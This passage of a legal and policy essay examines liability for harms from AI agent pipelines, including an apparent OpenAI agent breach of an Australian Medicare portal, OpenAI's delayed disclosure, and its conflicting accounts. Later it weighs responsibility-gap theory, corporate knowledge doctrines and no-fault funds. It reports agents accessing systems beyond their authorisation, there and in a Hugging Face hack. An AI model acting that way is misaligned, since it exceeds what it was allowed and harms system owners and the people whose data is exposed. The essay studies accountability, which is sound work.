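- **15 September:** they confirm that the weakness in the portal is real.
- **19 September:** nine days after the email, the news has reached the Prime Minister's office.

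OpenAI therefore took up to 54 days to find the breach and at least another 29 to report it. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary committee that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026), Kwon also agreed that the breach might never have become known without the company's email. OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and accepted that it should have responded better.

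The dates do not show when anyone at OpenAI first learned of the breach. Someone knew by the time of the August record, but that record does not show whether anyone was watching the run in June or saw a warning before the review. If a company knows whatever its logs contain, OpenAI may have known on 19 June. But it was searching billions of runs, and by October it was spending more than US$500,000 a day on AI models to go through about 50 petabytes of data for similar incidents. It would be odd to treat every log entry as something the company already knew.

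The agent's actions are also less clear than the dates. Martin (2026), in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal*, reported on 25 September that the portal's archived code directed visitors to an address that required no login, so the agent may not have needed to break in. Neither OpenAI nor the government had released the agent's logs by then. In its email of 10 September, however, OpenAI had said that the model made the server carry out instructions sent through the public interface. OpenAI also reported in that email no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but its statement later that month listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. A court would want the logs before choosing between these accounts.

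In October the government was still considering whether the breach had broken Australian law. If the offence requires that someone intended the access or knew it was unauthorised, a prosecutor faces the same difficulty as in the medicine case, because OpenAI says it did not intend the access and no published document identifies a person who knew in June.

Australia plans to create an AI safety regulator and require AI companies to report hacks (Stanciuc, 2026, *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach*). A reporting deadline could have shortened the 29 days between OpenAI's internal record and its email. To shorten the 54 days before that record, the law would also have to require companies to check what their agents have done.

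## Whether there is a responsibility gap and whether combined knowledge should close it

Even with complete records of what each agent and company did, the patient's lawyers might find that everyone involved had made at most a small mistake. This would be a responsibility gap, a harm that seems to call for blame although no person or company meets the conditions for it. A court could try to close the gap by combining what a company's employees and software knew and blaming the company. That makes sense only if such gaps exist and combined knowledge identifies the companies that deserve blame.

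### The gap and the problems that resemble it

The term comes from *The responsibility gap* (2004), where Matthias argues that people are responsible only for what they control, and that control requires knowing the relevant facts and being free to choose. A man who burns his house down with a candle is responsible, because everybody knows that candles can start fires. But if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because the user had no reason to expect it.

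A machine that keeps learning after its sale doesn't fit this scheme. In one of Matthias's examples, a robot dog learns that galloping saves its battery and runs into a small child. The manufacturer did not program the gallop, and the parents could not have expected it, so perhaps nobody had enough control to be responsible for the injury.

An accident can be nobody's fault without leaving a responsibility gap. Matthias also describes a technician on Earth who loses a remote-controlled vehicle in a hole on Mars because of a sandstorm and the 20 minutes that radio signals take to arrive. Nobody is to blame, and society shares the cost. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List (2021) uses a test by the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich to distinguish such accidents from gaps. A gap exists if something that can act but cannot bear responsibility causes the harm, nobody else is fully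 responsible, and a normal human who had done the same thing would have been.

A shortage of money or evidence is a different problem from a responsibility gap. If vendor Y is at fault but insolvent, the patient may go unpaid, but she knows whom to blame. If Y has deleted its logs, somebody may deserve blame and escape it. In the *problem of many hands*, so many people contribute to an outcome that it is hard to tell who is responsible. This happens in ministries and factories even where no AI is used, though the encyclopedia article *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that complex technology can make it worse. Many hands can produce a responsibility gap, but an investigator who works through everyone's contribution may still find someone at fault.

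Danaher's *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016) describes a gap that arises when people want to punish someone for a harm but nobody deserves punishment. People who suffer harm look for a wrongdoer to punish. Danaher cites experiments in which people say they favour deterrence but punish according to what the offender deserves. If a robot causes the harm, the victims may find nobody who intended it or was reckless or grossly negligent. Strict liability or an insurance fund can compensate them, but neither gives them someone who deserves punishment.

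Danaher accepts that this need not trouble someone who cares only about giving people what they deserve, since no guilty person has gone free. He worries that the public will want a scapegoat, perhaps a programmer who did nothing seriously wrong. A court that combined knowledge merely to satisfy the public would likewise be making a scapegoat of the company.

### The argument for combining knowledge

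A better argument for combining knowledge has four premises:

1. Some of the harms that pipelines cause deserve blame.
2. In some of these cases, no individual deserves it.
3. A company can deserve blame in its own right.
4. Combining what a company's people and systems knew shows whether it deserves blame.

A hurricane can do enormous damage without anyone deserving blame, and List warns against treating something as responsible just because there would otherwise be nobody to hold responsible. But a company's harms come from the actions of an agent with goals, and Himmelreich's comparison with a human helps to identify which of those harms call for blame. A pharmacist who read the notice about batch 114 and certified the batch anyway would deserve blame. In version 4, where two approved substitutions are dangerous together, a pharmacist who made both would not deserve blame if nobody could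 have known about the reaction.

The comparison is less decisive than it looks because it assumes that one person knows all the facts. A pharmacist who remembered the notice would be lying, but one who had read and forgotten it would only be careless. The distributor in version 1, whose software recorded the notice and then lost it, is more like the forgetful pharmacist. So some pipeline harms deserve blame, but mostly for negligence.

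Critics of the responsibility gap reply that somebody always decides to use the machine. One of Matthias's own examples gives them some support. A lift that learns from traffic patterns strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour. Matthias says that the manufacturer could not have predicted this, but he concedes in a footnote that the manufacturer might still be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning. Similarly, the distributor can predict that agent 2 will drop some notices, though not which ones, and it can refuse to let the pipeline certify medicines.

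The gap also depends on how autonomous the machine is, as IEET's *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap* explains in discussing Jain's work. A strongly autonomous robot acts for its own reasons and in light of its own experience. Agent 2 summarises records because someone told it to, so it is more like a tool.

The best reply to the critics is that each person's share of the blame may be very small. Danaher points out that large teams build sophisticated robots and that no member controls the result. List would hold people responsible for an AI system only if they knowingly operated, authorised or designed it, and their shares may not add up to the blame the harm seems to warrant. But it isn't obvious that they should, since two drivers who glance at their phones are equally careless even if only one hits a child.

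List's example of the *Herald of Free Enterprise* is more persuasive. The ferry sank in the English Channel in 1987, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found the ferry company very sloppy, with terrible safety procedures, yet nobody bore legal responsibility that seemed to match the disaster. The whole company was sloppy, so looking for one guilty employee missed most of what had gone wrong. England's later corporate manslaughter statute closes this gap by allowing a jury to judge such a company's management as a whole, without combining anyone's knowledge.

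A legislature could instead hold a senior manager responsible for a company's agents, much as armies hold commanders responsible for their troops. Danaher is wary of this. After the Second World War, the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita was executed for crimes his troops committed in the Philippines, although communications had broken down and he allegedly did not know about the crimes. When several vendors run a pipeline, there may also be no single manager in charge of it.

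**Companies as group agents.** A group agent is an organised group that has its own goals and beliefs and acts on them. List argues that some companies really are group agents. Economists have to treat firms as pursuing goals to explain what firms do, and we have provisional reason to accept as real whatever our best explanations require. Pedestrians on the same street are not a group agent, and neither are workers on strike, even though they cooperate.

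List and the philosopher Philip Pettit have studied how a group agent can reach a decision that none of its members would have made. Suppose three managers vote separately on three conditions for shipping a medicine, and the company ships if each condition wins a majority. If each manager rejects a different condition, every condition still passes two to one, and the company ships a medicine that no manager would have shipped.

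| | Stored cold enough? | Seal intact? | In date? | Would ship it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager A | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Manager B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Manager C | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Company | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Every manager thinks that the medicine is unfit to ship, and the company ships it.

Sceptics answer that only human beings can deserve blame, and that a fine on a company falls on its shareholders and staff. List replies that an agent is fit for blame if it can judge right from wrong and respond to that judgment, has the information it needs or reasonable access to it, and controls its choice. A company with a working ethics committee can arguably meet these conditions. Thomas (2021), in *Corporate Criminal Law Is Too Broad—Worse, It’s Too Narrow*, adds that the sceptics' objection counts against corporate criminal law as a whole. Anyone who accepts that companies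 can commit crimes still has to decide when they do.

It's less clear whether blaming a company satisfies people. Danaher recalls that after the 2008 financial crisis the public wanted bankers punished, not just banks. Thomas cites psychological research in which people readily blamed close-knit organisations, but blamed them less once someone singled out a guilty member. The two observations are compatible, because in 2008 many people believed particular bankers were guilty. If no employee did anything seriously wrong, blaming the company may seem more natural.

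This premise doesn't help much in version 2, where vendor X, vendor Y and the distributor each have their own goals and are connected only by contracts. On List's account they look more like people cooperating than like one group agent, so there is no single agent to which a court could attribute everything they knew.

The fourth premise is the weakest because combining the facts shows only that a company had certain information somewhere, while List's condition also requires reasonable access to it. In the shipping example, the company combined three votes by a procedure it had chosen, so the decision was its own. The distributor in version 1 had no procedure for combining the notice and the certificate, so a court that combines them afterwards attributes to the distributor a belief it never formed.

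The premise is more plausible if it says that a company deserves blame when it had the information and no good excuse for failing to use it. A court that finds combined knowledge then has to examine the company's systems, as Elliott and Bant recommend. Thomas is open to reviving the collective knowledge doctrine if courts update it with recent work on group attitudes, but concedes that the old version may apply to companies that did nothing wrong.

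### Innocent mistakes and deliberate ignorance

Thomas mainly criticizes the American rule of *respondeat superior* as too broad because it ignores how hard a company tried to prevent its employee's crime. Under this rule, a court can even convict a company that was the victim of the crime. One court held Sun-Diamond, a growers' company, guilty over money that an employee had taken from it and shared with a politician.

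The rule is also too narrow, because it requires a single employee to have committed the whole crime. In Thomas's example, a board votes to buy a foreign official's private business as a bribe. No director can approve the purchase alone, so no director commits the act of bribery, although a prosecutor could probably charge the directors with conspiracy. Thomas expects machine learning to make this problem worse, because it hides how each person contributed to a decision. Most American corporate prosecutions already involve organisations with fifty or fewer employees, where one person is more likely to have committed the whole crime.

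Thomas worries more about rules that are too narrow than about rules that are too broad. Under a broad rule, prosecutors can choose not to charge companies that don't deserve it, and strict requirements of intent or knowledge protect some of those they do charge, but prosecutors cannot lawfully extend a narrow rule. This is a good argument for attributing an algorithm's output to the company that uses it, which Thomas also suggests. It is a poor one for adding up knowledge, because that would weaken those requirements and leave innocent companies to rely mostly on prosecutors' restraint.

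Adding up knowledge also treats a distributor that checks every certificate against the original notices, but lets one error through, the same as a distributor that never checks. As Diamantis pointed out, it also gives companies a reason not to investigate. Thomas describes a similar problem with *respondeat superior*, which gives no credit for compliance work that makes wrongdoing easier to discover. For example, suppose a company commits ten violations a year, each carrying a fine of 1,000,000, and the authorities discover 10% of them. Its expected fines are 1,000,000 a year. An audit programme costing 200,000 a year would cut the violations to six but raise the chance of discovery to 50%, so the company would expect to pay 3,200,000 in fines and audit costs. If the law cut fines by three quarters for companies that audit themselves, the expected total would fall to 950,000, slightly less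 than the company would pay without audits.

The doctrines differ in how well they protect careful companies and in whether they reward companies for keeping fewer records or giving work to outside vendors.

| Approach | A careful company makes one slip | A company keeps fewer records | A company moves steps to vendors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding up employees' knowledge (United States) | Counts as knowing | Counts as knowing less | Counts as knowing less, unless the vendors are its legal agents |
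| Looking for one guilty senior person (England) | Not guilty | Safer, unless managers suspected the truth | Usually safer |
| Inferring intentions from systems (Australia) | Probably an honest mistake | The lack of records may count against it | Depends on its control over the vendors |
| Duty to organise knowledge (Germany) | May still count as knowing | Gains little | Usually safer, unless it outsourced its own duty |
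| Combining conduct to prove negligence (Canada) | Not guilty unless senior officers fell markedly short | Gains little | Contractors' conduct can count |

The Canadian rule works best overall because it covers contractors but still requires a separate failing by senior officers, though it applies only to offences of negligence. The English approach protects a careful distributor just as well, but a careless distributor also escapes liability if no senior person was guilty.

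The German duty is the best response to a company that keeps fewer records, but it is much less useful against one that splits its pipeline, because it normally covers only what the company controls. No rule based on knowledge handles both tactics well. Negligence does better because a company can be careless in choosing vendors whose records it cannot see.

### Alternatives to blame

*No-fault funds.* *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025), a report for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, considers funds that would pay people harmed by AI agents without asking who was at fault. The model is the American vaccine injury programme, which has paid more than $4 billion since the 1980s. The patient would only have to show that she suffered a harm the fund covers. The fund could pay her even in version 4, where perhaps nobody could have known about the dangerous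 combination.

Under a fund, nobody tries to find out who did wrong, and companies may take less care if a common pool pays for their mistakes. If joining is voluntary, the safest companies may stay out to avoid subsidising the others. Nobody yet has good enough data on harm from agents to set the contributions. Haykel suggests starting with small trials and keeping some liability. The American oil spill fund, for instance, pays victims when the polluter can't or won't, and then tries to recover the money from the polluter.

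*Immunity in return for audits or disclosure.* Haykel also examines two American bills. One, the RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in 2025, would protect developers from liability for errors their AI makes when licensed professionals use it, provided the developers publish details of the system's limits and known failures. The professionals would be responsible for the errors. A pharmacist who relied on agent 3 could therefore be liable for a warning that agent 2 had dropped.

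California's SB 813, as it stood in 2025, would have let private organisations certify developers after an audit. A certified developer would have had a defence against claims for injury or property damage. Haykel objects that certifiers might compete for customers by being lenient, and that the state's attorney general might not know enough to notice if they did.

*California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the legislature passed a later version of the bill in 2026, under which California would certify independent verifiers by 2028. The bill then went to the governor, according to Telecompaper's *Californian law-makers back voluntary AI safety framework with third-party checks*. A state can certify verifiers without granting immunity to the companies they approve, so the vote alone is not evidence that legislators support immunity.

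Stan also reports that the AI evaluator METR investigated the hack of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. The investigation used $400,000 worth of AI processing, and OpenAI paid for it. An auditor that depends on the company it audits is a weak substitute for a court. The Center for Democracy and Technology warns in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) that badly designed outside assessment could protect AI companies more than people.

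Immunity removes the victim's claim and relies on audits to prevent the harm, which is a bad trade for a patient whom the audit failed to protect. Haykel's narrower versions, which would cap damages or protect a certified developer only against its own customers, are more reasonable. Under the second, the distributor could not sue Y, but the patient could. A House Democrat's draft bill, described in Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*, would instead make it easier for victims to sue developers.

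*Accepting responsibility in advance.* List would forbid companies to use autonomous AI in high-stakes settings unless the system itself is fit to bear responsibility or its legal representatives accept full responsibility for it. List thinks an AI system could in principle be fit to bear responsibility, but it would need to make moral judgments and respond to them. For now, having legal representatives accept responsibility is more practical. Before letting the pipeline certify medicines, the distributor would have to accept responsibility for the certificates and show that it had insurance or other funds to pay for any harm.

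Requiring a company to accept responsibility in advance would give the patient someone to claim compensation from and remove the advantage of splitting the pipeline. It would also keep some useful systems off the market if no company was willing to accept responsibility for them. But a company that accepted responsibility is not dishonest just because a certificate turns out to be false, so the arrangement justifies compensation better than punishment.

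The law could leave the loss with the person harmed, as negligence law already does when nobody was careless. The argument for this is that moving the loss to someone else costs money, mostly in lawyers' fees, and prevents nothing if nobody could have avoided the harm. But the person harmed then gets no compensation, and companies have little reason to look for undiscovered dangers.

In Matthias's Mars accident, the public pays for a lost vehicle, whereas in version 4 the patient would bear an injury from a pipeline that the distributor ran for its own benefit. If the reaction was unknowable, punishing the distributor would be unjust, but that does not justify leaving her uncompensated. A fund financed by the companies that use such pipelines would be fairer to both the patient and the distributor.
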